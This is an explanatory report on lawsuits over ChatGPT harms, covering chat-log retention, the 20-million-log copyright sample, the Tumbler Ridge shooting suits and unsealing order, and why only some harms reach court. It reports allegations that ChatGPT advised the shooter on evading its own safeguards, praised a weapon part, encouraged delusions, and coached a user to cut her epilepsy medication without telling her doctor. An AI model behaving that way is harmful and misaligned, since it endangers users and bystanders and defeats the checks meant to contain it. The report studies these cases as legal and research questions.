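OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it. Adam Raine died 32 days before the court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, so any he had deleted may already have been erased. Soelberg died 12 weeks after the order took effect. If he had an ordinary consumer account, OpenAI should have kept any chats he deleted in those weeks.

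The publishers dispute whether OpenAI obeyed. In a motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that it kept deleting conversations after 13 May. According to the motion, Wang said at a February 2026 hearing that there was "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded in August by accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of wanting an "end run around proving their case". It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the motion. If the publishers are right, chats that Soelberg deleted may also be gone.

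### How the 20 million logs were chosen

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, and later asked the court for 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million. According to The Decoder, OpenAI estimated that preparing 20 million would take about 12 weeks, compared with 36 for 120 million, and its expert, the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, called the smaller sample statistically valid. The publishers accepted 20 million but reserved the right to ask for more.

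In August 2025 the newspapers gave OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations, which they had picked using metadata such as dates. They could not see the contents, so they could not choose conversations that helped their case. They say they tried to represent ChatGPT's output as a whole, but it is unclear exactly how they drew the list. OpenAI then had to retrieve the conversations from compressed storage and remove details that identified users. Brodkin (2025) reported in *OpenAI slams court order* that each log is a complete conversation with several prompts and answers. The sample therefore contains many more messages than conversations, and probably fewer users.

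The final sample differs from the list. News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI deleted about 5 per cent of the chosen conversations before producing the sample and replaced them with others. They say it replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error". Elsewhere in the motion they put the total at 10 per cent, or more than two million, but the 5 per cent and the 731,402 add up to nearer 9 per cent. Replacing conversations would bias the sample little if OpenAI lost the originals at random, but users decide which chats to delete, and they may be more likely to delete the ones that embarrass or frighten them.

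### Privacy objections and access limits

OpenAI and the publishers then disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. Wang's order, dated 7 November 2025 and docketed publicly on 10 November, required OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. On 3 December she refused to reconsider, and Stein affirmed her rulings on 5 January 2026.

OpenAI (2025) objected that removing names, contact details and account numbers does not make a conversation anonymous or harmless, because someone's medical history or immigration problem stays in the text. It cited AOL's 2006 release of searches by 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Two New York Times reporters worked out from the searches who one woman was. OpenAI also pointed out that the ChatGPT users had no chance to object. This objection would be even stronger if the logs were opened to researchers studying harm, who would be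 looking for the most painful conversations.

OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample for passages that matched the publishers' articles and produce only the conversations that contained them. For the rest, it would supply labels from automated classifiers, which sort conversations by type without anyone having to read them. The publishers themselves estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of the 20 million conversations, or about 200 to 1,200, were directly relevant. In a letter to the judge, News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for avoiding disclosure.

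Wang decided that conversations without newspaper text could still be relevant, because OpenAI's defence depended partly on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details and the protective order. Stein agreed that the publishers needed the whole sample. According to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, the publishers can search it but may not copy or print material that is not directly relevant.

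OpenAI produced the first version on 15 December 2025. It had used an AI tool to black out text, and the tool made about 19 billion redactions, an average of roughly 950 per conversation if the production held all 20 million. Wang called the data "unusable", according to the sanctions motion. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

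In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predated its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI had collected these logs for its own purposes and argued that they were not representative. Pooling them with the 20 million as one sample could therefore mislead a researcher.

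### Measuring something rare

Experts in the copyright case have already used the sample to estimate how often a rare event occurs. OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of word-for-word reproduction, a rate of 0.00012 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). OpenAI says an expert for The Times and the Daily News papers got almost the same rate, 0.00011 per cent.

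A count of 24 is small enough that a new random sample of the same size could easily contain 15 or 35 by chance. The publishers' main complaint is about bias, which a larger sample would not fix. They argue that OpenAI's replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up news online, and they want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample. As of 2 November 2026, Stein had not ruled on whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

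Harm researchers could ask a similar question. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a user's statement that people close to them are plotting against them. This rate is invented for the example. The expected number in the sample is:

20,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2,000 conversations

That is enough for a precise estimate. If the sample were random, chance would usually move the count by no more than about 90 in either direction. Researchers could read the 2,000 conversations and work out how often ChatGPT agreed with the user, questioned the belief or suggested talking to someone.

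Conversations about such fears would be harder to find than newspaper text, because people describe the fears in many different words. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the irrelevant conversations, it would produce about 200,000 false alarms, or 100 for every real case. Someone would still have to read many harmless chats to find the real cases.

Deletion could also distort the result. Suppose users had deleted a million of the chosen conversations, and that these were ten times as likely as the others to be relevant, at 1 in 1,000. They would have contained 1,000 relevant conversations, while a million ordinary replacements would contain about 100. Replacing 5 per cent of the logs would therefore have reduced the number of relevant conversations from 2,900 to 2,000, a loss of almost a third.

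### One man's log and 20 million strangers' chats

Soelberg's full log, read alongside what police know about his life, could show how his beliefs and ChatGPT's replies changed from week to week. But it came to attention because he killed his mother and himself. It cannot show how many other users had similar conversations and harmed nobody, so it would not establish whether his exchanges with ChatGPT were unusual.

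The newspaper sample has the opposite problem. It could show how ChatGPT usually responds to a frightened or delusional user, but not what the user did next. Researchers could not match a conversation to a death certificate after OpenAI had removed the names. They also might not be able to tell whether two conversations came from the same person, so a belief that took months to develop could look like a handful of unrelated chats.

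If the sample covers the same months as the publishers' request for 120 million logs, it also ends in November 2024, before the final months of Adam Raine's conversations and before Soelberg's death. OpenAI has also changed its models since then. The sample would still be a useful comparison for GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024 and is the model at issue in both cases.

No outside researcher can make the comparison now. The court allowed access for the copyright case, and the protective order limits what the parties may do with the logs. OpenAI could run the study itself or let independent researchers run it on OpenAI's computers and take away only totals. The publishers' experts have shown that outsiders can analyse the data under restrictions, although the two sides spent months in court before the experts could start.

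### Deletion, retention and access after death

How much of a log survives depends on the account type and what the user deleted. The retention rules below come from OpenAI's 2025 explanation, and the last column shows who the company said the preservation order covered.

| Account | Who controls the chats | What OpenAI does with them | Covered by the 2025 order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, Plus and Pro | The user | Erases them within 30 days of deletion | Yes |
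| Team | Each user | Erases deleted or unsaved chats within 30 days | Yes |
| Enterprise and Edu | The organisation's administrators | Erases deleted chats within 30 days | No |
| API, the service for software developers | The business customer | Removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | Nobody, because OpenAI stores no chats | Does not log them | No |

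On a consumer account, a chat normally stays in the history unless the user deletes it. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat setting keeps a conversation out of the history and schedules it for deletion. Someone who opens a dead relative's account may therefore see a history that looks complete but lacks both temporary and deleted chats. OpenAI makes exceptions to deletion when it has to keep data for legal or security reasons.

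The 30 days after which OpenAI usually erases deleted chats can pass before a family knows there is anything to look for. Adams's estate sued 128 days after her death, more than three months after any chats her son had deleted would normally have been erased. A US company must preserve relevant evidence once it has notice of a likely lawsuit, so a lawyer's letter in the first few weeks may save chats that a later court order could not recover.

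OpenAI has no clear public policy on what happens to an account when its user dies, according to an Ars Technica report summarised by Particle.news. Google lets users name someone to receive their data after they die, but ChatGPT has no equivalent setting, according to the personal blog veda.ng. The blog is a weak source, but few others compare several companies. Facebook lets users name a "legacy contact", who can manage a memorial page but cannot read private messages.

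Families therefore depend on a password, an unlocked device, OpenAI's cooperation or a court. The Stored Communications Act may limit what the company will release voluntarily, and none of these routes gives a family the right to see a log soon after a death. Relatives can also destroy evidence by accident, because deleting an account starts the same 30-day period as deleting a chat. A family that closes a dead person's ChatGPT account along with their bank and phone accounts could lose the whole conversation history.

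## The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits: making conversation logs public

The public has seen only those of Stein-Erik Soelberg's ChatGPT conversations that he chose to film. In a later case, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release of a killer's conversations despite OpenAI's objections. She made the order on 3 December 2026, in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

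On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself dead. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). A web page by Edelson PC (2026), a law firm representing some of the victims, wrongly places all eight killings at the school.

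OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violent content, but she continued to use the chatbot through a second account. The company has said it considered alerting the police but did not, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" about this. Since OpenAI has stated these facts, the plaintiffs are unlikely to need a trial to establish them, and the dispute is about whether they make the company responsible.

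### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued in March, alleging that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack. On 29 April, Edelson PC filed seven suits in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The claims include negligence, wrongful death, product liability, and aiding and abetting. The plaintiffs chose California partly because of caps on damages for pain and suffering, according to the radio station GX94.

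In September, school staff and former students who had witnessed the shooting filed 30 more lawsuits (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Global News counted 37 claims in total (*Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

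The province then sued in California too. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced the suit on 21 September and said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

OpenAI wants the cases heard in Canada. It argues that much of the evidence about causation is in British Columbia, as are the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials who could testify, and that a California court cannot compel these witnesses to appear (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). It has also filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It is unclear whether Corley has ruled on any of these requests.

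### The leaked conversations

Most of what the public knew about the conversations before December came from Mother Jones, an American magazine. Its article *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) covered the first California suits in April. In late September, the magazine published what it said were some of Van Rootselaar's exchanges with ChatGPT. According to the article, the chatbot had vividly described violence in a classroom and advised her on getting round its own safeguards. A November article reported that ChatGPT had praised a weapon part she had made and suggested improvements.

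The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) pointed out that the September article did not disclose its sources. The second article quoted several unnamed people. The Canadian Press wrote of "alleged interactions" with ChatGPT, but the published summary of Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (2026) states as fact that the chatbot "taught the shooter" to evade its safeguards. It also says that the magazine's reporter, Mark Follman, was still trying to get answers from OpenAI.

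Sharma said she was shocked by the excerpts, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). Three days earlier, she had complained that OpenAI would not give the province the chats. Her government was suing over the conversations, and part of what it knew about them apparently came from a magazine.

### The burden of proof for secrecy

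By November the plaintiffs had access to enough of the logs to quote them in court papers, and OpenAI and Altman asked Corley to keep the material sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) is the fullest press account of her decision.

Federal courts presume that the public may see their records, so OpenAI and Altman had to justify secrecy. In an unrelated dispute between two technology companies, another judge of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, set out the test in *Order re Motions to Seal*. The court needs "compelling reasons" to seal a filing that is "more than tangentially related to the merits" of a case, as a complaint easily is.

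Corley found that OpenAI and Altman had not "met their burden" of giving specific reasons strong enough to outweigh the tradition of public access. She called a "blanket" request covering all the chats "particularly inappropriate" because media coverage had already made many of them known.

One objection to this last reason is that if publicity weakens the case for sealing, anyone who wants a document opened has a motive to leak it. Another is that publishing some messages does not make the rest less private. But sealing the messages that had already appeared in a magazine would have protected very little, and readers would have had no way to check the magazine's selection.

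### OpenAI's three legal arguments

OpenAI relied first on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits the disclosure of users' stored messages. Google had cited the same law in the Leo Barber case. Corley held that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT.

When Congress passed the Act in 1986, it mainly had in mind businesses that carry messages between people and businesses that store or process data for customers. ChatGPT users are writing to OpenAI's own software, so it is debatable whether the company is carrying a message to anyone. OpenAI has a better argument that it stores data for customers, because it keeps the conversations. The Act also restricts the companies that hold messages, but in this case the plaintiffs wanted to quote them.

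In *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, British Columbia lawyer Lee (2026) takes the ruling as a sign that users have little protection once a court is involved. That is a fair practical warning, but the legal holding is narrower. Corley decided that OpenAI had failed to make its case, and the company could argue the point more fully elsewhere. Her decision does not bind other judges, but if they follow it, OpenAI will find it harder to rely on the Act when relatives or a coroner ask for a dead user's chats. This would have little effect on Google, since email is the sort of service the Act was meant to cover.

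OpenAI's second argument was that publication could harm the investigation by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Police sometimes have good reason to keep evidence private, for example so that witnesses describe what they remember rather than what they have read. But the RCMP had not asked for sealing and, according to Lee, took no position on it. The province opposed sealing. A Canadian police force might stay out of an American civil case for many reasons, so the RCMP's silence is weak evidence that publication would do no harm. Still, OpenAI made its claim without support from the investigators.

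OpenAI's third argument relied on British Columbia's privacy law. Corley dismissed this as a "vague reference" and noted that no person or body from the province had claimed a privacy interest, although the motions had been pending for more than a month.

That reasoning works better for public bodies than for individuals. A classmate or relative whom Van Rootselaar mentioned to ChatGPT may not know the log contains their name, and so would have had no reason to write to a court in California.

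### What stays hidden

At the plaintiffs' request, Corley allowed narrow redactions of "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. The two sides must meet within 14 days to work out a "narrowly tailored proposal" for filing those conversations under seal. According to Lee, she also let the parties withhold some names for safety reasons, which gives at least some protection to people who never came to court.

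The plaintiffs had also asked to redact "potential minor sexual content". Corley refused because ChatGPT's responses to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the cases. She said this included "the fact it allegedly responded" to requests for violent sexual fantasies. She ruled only on what the public could read, not on whether that allegation was true.

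Her two decisions on redaction follow a workable distinction. Jurors and readers can understand that a chatbot gave someone advice about weapons without seeing the advice, but they will find it much harder to judge how a chatbot treated a disturbed teenager if the most disturbing exchanges are missing.

### The release on 8 December

Corley ordered that the documents be released on 8 December, apart from the conversations about weapons and explosives. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs were to file amended complaints that day with extensive quotations from the chats, so headlines about the release of "the logs" may be misleading. The parties had until 10 December to discuss redactions to the complete logs, and until 17 December to file motions on anything they still wanted sealed. Faisal's outlet is small and the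 Canadian Press does not distinguish between the quotations and the complete logs, so the timetable needs checking against the court's docket.

On 8 December, Lee wrote that the unsealing was still scheduled for that day, and it is unclear how much had been made public by the end of the day. If Faisal is right, the public would first see passages chosen by the plaintiffs' lawyers, with the same risk of selective quotation as in the Raine case. Any count OpenAI gives of how often ChatGPT refused a request or directed the user to help would also need to be checked against the complete logs.

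### A leaked log and a released log

Readers of leaked messages have to trust both the reporter and a source known only to the reporter. The source may have picked the worst passages, had only some of the messages, or changed the text before handing it over. Follman may have checked all this carefully, but readers cannot tell how.

Both sides know where a log filed in court came from. OpenAI holds the originals and has good reason to point out a misquotation, and a judge can punish a lawyer who files altered evidence. Readers can normally see where text has been redacted. The log may still be incomplete, because the user may have deleted chats or opened another account.

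Corley, who could compare the sealed filings with the press coverage, wrote in her ruling that many of the communications were already publicly known. At least some of the leaked excerpts are therefore probably close to the real messages. But she was ruling on secrecy and did not need to check each quotation.

The released log could show when ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar the reported advice on evading safeguards. The News International places it after OpenAI banned her first account, while the Canadian Press' summary of the same article gives no date. If the advice came before the ban, it may have been in the account that OpenAI closed, and OpenAI's staff could have seen it. If it came afterwards, the question is why nobody had noticed the second account.

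### The case for keeping such logs sealed

OpenAI lost its argument for secrecy, but there are better reasons for secrecy than the ones it proved. Lee notes that people tell chatbots things they would otherwise write in a diary or tell a therapist. If users expect strangers to read their chats after a disaster, some may stop confiding in chatbots. Some of those users might then miss a referral to someone who could help.

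Van Rootselaar could not object to publication, and press accounts mention nobody speaking for her estate. Many readers will feel that she gave up any claim to privacy when she killed eight people, but her relatives, friends and doctors still have one. A log that covers months of someone's life will probably mention some of them, and in a small town, neighbours could recognise them even without their names.

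Publication could also encourage imitators. Researchers who study mass shootings have long worried that detailed coverage gives attackers the fame they wanted and others a model to follow. Redacting the weapons advice removes practical instructions, but admirers could still read the shooter's thoughts at length. Corley's refusal to redact the violent sexual material strengthens this concern.

A court could limit some of these harms by letting independent researchers study the full log under a confidentiality order and publish only their analysis. But the public would then have to rely on the researchers' account, and the families still could not quote the messages openly. Canadian police can seek a log through a production order, as Lee explains, so a criminal investigation does not depend on publication in California.

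### The decision not to call the police

In the Raine and Garcia cases, the chatbot user died, and the parents had their own child's privacy to protect. Most of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs had no such tie to the user. They wanted the chats published, while OpenAI wanted them sealed. The bank suing over Suzanne Adams's death is in a similar position to these plaintiffs because it represents a victim, not the user.

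Eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI had identified this user, closed her account and decided not to tell the police. To judge that decision, a court would need more than the conversation logs. It would also need the reviewers' notes, the company's rules at the time for referring users to the police, and any messages between staff and managers.

The plaintiffs in the September suits allege that executives put OpenAI's image ahead of safety. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) quotes an emailed denial from Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. He called it "absolutely false" that the executive Chris Lehane had been involved in the "original referral decision", and said political and public relations considerations had played no part. The statement was not sworn, but lawyers could use discovery to compare it with emails from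 June 2025.

Hindsight could distort judgments of what OpenAI knew. The most alarming messages in the press may come from Van Rootselaar's second account, and nothing she wrote after June 2025 can show what the reviewers knew when they banned the first. The parents who sued in March allege that OpenAI knew she was planning a mass attack. OpenAI says it banned her for violent content, which could mean anything from a specific plan to gruesome fiction. A fair assessment would also look at the other users OpenAI banned for similar content around the same time, most of whom presumably never attacked anyone.

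The Canadian Press reports that Van Rootselaar set up her second account after the ban, but Lee writes that it "stayed active", which could mean that it already existed. If she set it up after the ban, OpenAI failed to recognise a returning user. If it already existed, OpenAI closed one of her accounts and overlooked the other. The company has since promised to get better at detecting repeat offenders and to improve how it refers threats to the police. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later improvements like these to prove earlier negligence.

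Even a full set of OpenAI's records would not show what the police would have done with a warning. That evidence would have to come from officers in British Columbia and from anyone there who already knew about Van Rootselaar's state of mind. According to Lee, the province's privacy commissioner is also seeking the chat logs and OpenAI's records of its decision not to report her, so the commissioner may provide some answers before any trial.

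## Which harms reach a court

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs knew that the killer had used ChatGPT because OpenAI had acknowledged banning her account. Most bereaved families don't get that kind of disclosure. A harm leaves a record in an American court only if someone finds the conversations, suspects that they mattered, and has a lawyer and a claim that the law recognises. The evidence gets tested only if the suit also survives arbitration clauses and early motions to dismiss.

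Cases drop out at each stage, often for reasons that have little to do with how much harm a chatbot did. This causes selection bias, meaning that the cases on record differ systematically from the rest.

### Finding the conversations

Sophie Rottenberg, 29, died by suicide on 4 February 2025. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*. According to Giacomazzo, in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*, she called the chatbot Harry, left hundreds of pages of conversations with it, and had its help editing her suicide note.

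Sophie's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote in The New York Times in August 2025 that the family found the chats five months after the death. If Sophie had deleted them in her last days, OpenAI would normally have erased them by early March, and her family might never have known they existed.

Giacomazzo mentions no lawsuit by the family, and two web searches found none. The public knows about Sophie because her mother writes for a living, and a count of court cases would leave Sophie out. In a similar case, a Canadian mother did sue OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that the daughter had confided in ChatGPT on the night she died. These accounts don't explain why one family sued and the other apparently did not.

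### Suspecting the chatbot

Even a family that knows about the conversations may see no reason to connect them with the death. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). Doctors use this term when someone with epilepsy dies suddenly and they find no other cause. Many families would have accepted that explanation without investigating further.

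Wan's parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for reducing her epilepsy medication and later sped it up. They also allege that it described her new symptoms as part of recovery and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor. They claim that the lower dose contributed to her death, but not that it was the only cause.

In *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, Dupré (2026) wrote that Wan "died of a seizure". This goes further than the medical examiner's reported finding, because SUDEP can occur without evidence of a seizure. Dupré also reported that Wan had been having seizures almost daily since about 2021, when her medication became less effective. OpenAI could argue that she was already at high risk, much as it has argued about Adam Raine.

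By 2025 Wan was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, writing in Chinese. The New York Times found in the logs that she had asked at least 158 times about concerns with reducing the medication. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly did not. Finding this meant reading a great deal of Chinese, and a family without the time or help to do that might have missed it.

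ChatGPT reportedly described a "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told the newspaper they had never heard. If ChatGPT replied in Chinese, the English phrase is a translation and may sound odder than the original.

Users who survive can sue for themselves, but they are unlikely to do so while they still believe what the chatbot told them. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced suits for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. It alleges that ChatGPT caused both to suffer psychosis and says they are now recovering.

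### Finding a lawyer

American injury lawyers usually earn a share of any money they win and nothing if they lose, so they choose cases carefully. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the Raines, called cases about unsettled technology law riskier and "hard to value" in an article on the website of his firm, Edelson PC. Lawyers facing that risk will tend to prefer cases with a long and shocking chat log, a young victim and a serious injury. Nobody publishes a count of the families lawyers turn away.

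Small losses are even less likely to reach a court. Bad tax advice from a chatbot might cost someone a few thousand dollars, but suing OpenAI would cost far more. A family abroad also has to learn that it can sue in California. The father of Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old who died in Lebanon, found American lawyers, but other families in his position may never have thought to look for them.

### A claim the law recognises

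A court can only consider a harm that fits an existing legal claim. In June 2026 Michael Lines sued OpenAI on his own behalf, and Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists seven claims. Four allege two faults, defective design and failure to warn. His lawyers plead each fault once as negligence and once as strict product liability, which does not require proof that the company was careless. If a judge rejects one version, the other may still proceed.

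Negligence law normally requires an actual injury. In *Visible to the Court*, a study of American federal court opinions, Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026) point out that near-misses are therefore unlikely to lead to litigation. If ChatGPT gave two people the same dangerous medical advice and only one followed it, only that person would have much of a case, though safety researchers would want to know about both incidents.

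Plaintiffs have alleged more varied harms since the Raine suit. In April 2026 a woman alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him produce false reports about her mental health, which he sent to her family and clients (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). A Florida pastor alleged that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

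Wan's parents also made the unusual argument that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). This would let them challenge the medical advice itself as well as the product's design.

People may sue months after a harm occurs, so the wider range of claims does not show that chatbots have begun to cause new kinds of harm. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* announced a suit in which Sam Nelson's parents allege that he died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025 after following medical advice from ChatGPT. He died almost three months before the Raines sued, but his parents sued after they did, so a list ordered by filing date would make medical harm look more recent than it was.

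### Arbitration and early motions

Many companies' terms of use require customers to take disputes to arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury. At the 2025 Senate hearing where Megan Garcia spoke, a mother testifying as Jane Doe said that Character.AI had forced her family's case into arbitration. She said the company relied on terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and argued that they capped its liability at $100. The company denied asserting that limit in her case.

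The public knows about this dispute because she described it to senators. Arbitration normally leaves little in the public record, so nobody can say how many other chatbot cases have ended that way. Some families can avoid arbitration. Courts often let people out of contracts they made as children, and relatives suing over a death can argue that they never accepted the terms themselves.

A suit that stays in court may still fail before anyone examines the evidence. Yu and colleagues give the example of *Force v. Facebook*, a case about the site's recommendation of content linked to terrorist attacks. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claims, so it never decided whether the recommendations had caused harm. Section 230 generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. It is a less obvious defence for a chatbot's maker, because the chatbot produces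 the words itself.

Most of Garcia's claims survived early motions before she settled, but the coordinated San Francisco suits have not yet passed that stage. A complaint stays public even if a court dismisses the suit, so early motions affect how many allegations are tested more than how many the public can read.

### Why suits arrive in batches

A few specialist law firms and advocacy groups bring many of the suits. Edelson PC filed seven of the Tumbler Ridge suits and also represents the Raines, alongside Tech Justice Law (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed the seven Californian suits of November 2025 on the same day (Ortutay, 2025).

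The busiest two days for new filings so far may be 13 and 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 complaints: eight from state attorneys general, four from private plaintiffs in San Francisco, and a proposed class action about children's data. The states used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix credit Tech Justice Law with all four San Francisco suits, but the group's own press release covers only three, so the 13 complaints could be the work of three or four legal teams.

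A graph of filings by month would show when lawyers were ready to file, not when people were harmed. It would also count some events many times and could miss others. The Tumbler Ridge shooting had led to 37 private claims by September 2026, according to one news count, while Sophie Rottenberg's death had apparently led to none.

Clustering affects the content of the complaints as well as their number. When several complaints by one firm describe ChatGPT as manipulative in similar words, the repetition may come from the firm's drafting, so it is weak evidence that the families independently noticed the same thing. Publicity can also bring in more cases of the same kind, because a parent who reads about one lawsuit may check a dead child's ChatGPT account, while a parent whose child used an obscure app has no similar news to prompt a search.

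Coordinating the lawsuits makes further ones cheaper, since plaintiffs can share OpenAI's internal documents. Lawyers may then accept cases that would have been too weak or too expensive to bring alone. If so, the suits filed in 2027 could differ from those filed in 2025 even if users' experiences had not changed.

### Suits by state attorneys general

State governments can sue without waiting for a bereaved family to find a lawyer. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. They rely mainly on consumer protection law, which prohibits companies from misleading the public. They mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

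This lets the states include harms that would rarely support a private suit. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs makes allegations about suicides and mass shootings in its complaint, but it also alleges that professionals have suffered public humiliation and that users have lost critical thinking skills. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

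The eight states suing OpenAI want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want limits on developing self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A state could win by showing that OpenAI misled customers, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

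OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Some teenagers could still use it far more than that. If 99 teenagers spent ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and one spent eight hours, the average would be under 15 minutes.

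Politics also influences which states sue. Of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI, all but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. By comparison, 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. If a state has not sued, that is not evidence that its residents have been harmed less.

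### What federal opinions contain

Yu and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to learn which AI disputes reach American courts. They searched GovInfo, the federal government's publications site, for court opinions (judges' written explanations of their decisions) that mention artificial intelligence or machine learning. Their last search, on 25 April 2026, found 727 opinions with a search term in the first ten pages. One of the researchers read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 from 2006 to 2026.

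The team developed seven categories by reading small batches of cases together, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the remaining opinions. Two people checked 50 of these. The reported agreement was 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

The paper's text gives a total of 559 opinions, but its summary table gives 469. The difference of 90 is entirely in one category, "AI in Legal Proceedings", which has 217 opinions in the text but only 127 according to the table's percentages. Most of the opinions in this category involve someone using AI to prepare court papers, so the category has little to do with harm from AI products. Without it, 342 opinions remain, and the researchers use that total when they count litigants and technologies.

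| Subject of the dispute | Opinions | Share of 559 | Share of 469 | Share of 342 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 or 127 | 38.8% | 27.1% | Left out |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | 28.8% | 39.5% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | 18.3% | 25.1% |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | 9.2% | 12.6% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| Justice and equity | 22 | 3.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
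| Anti-competition | 18 | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.3% |

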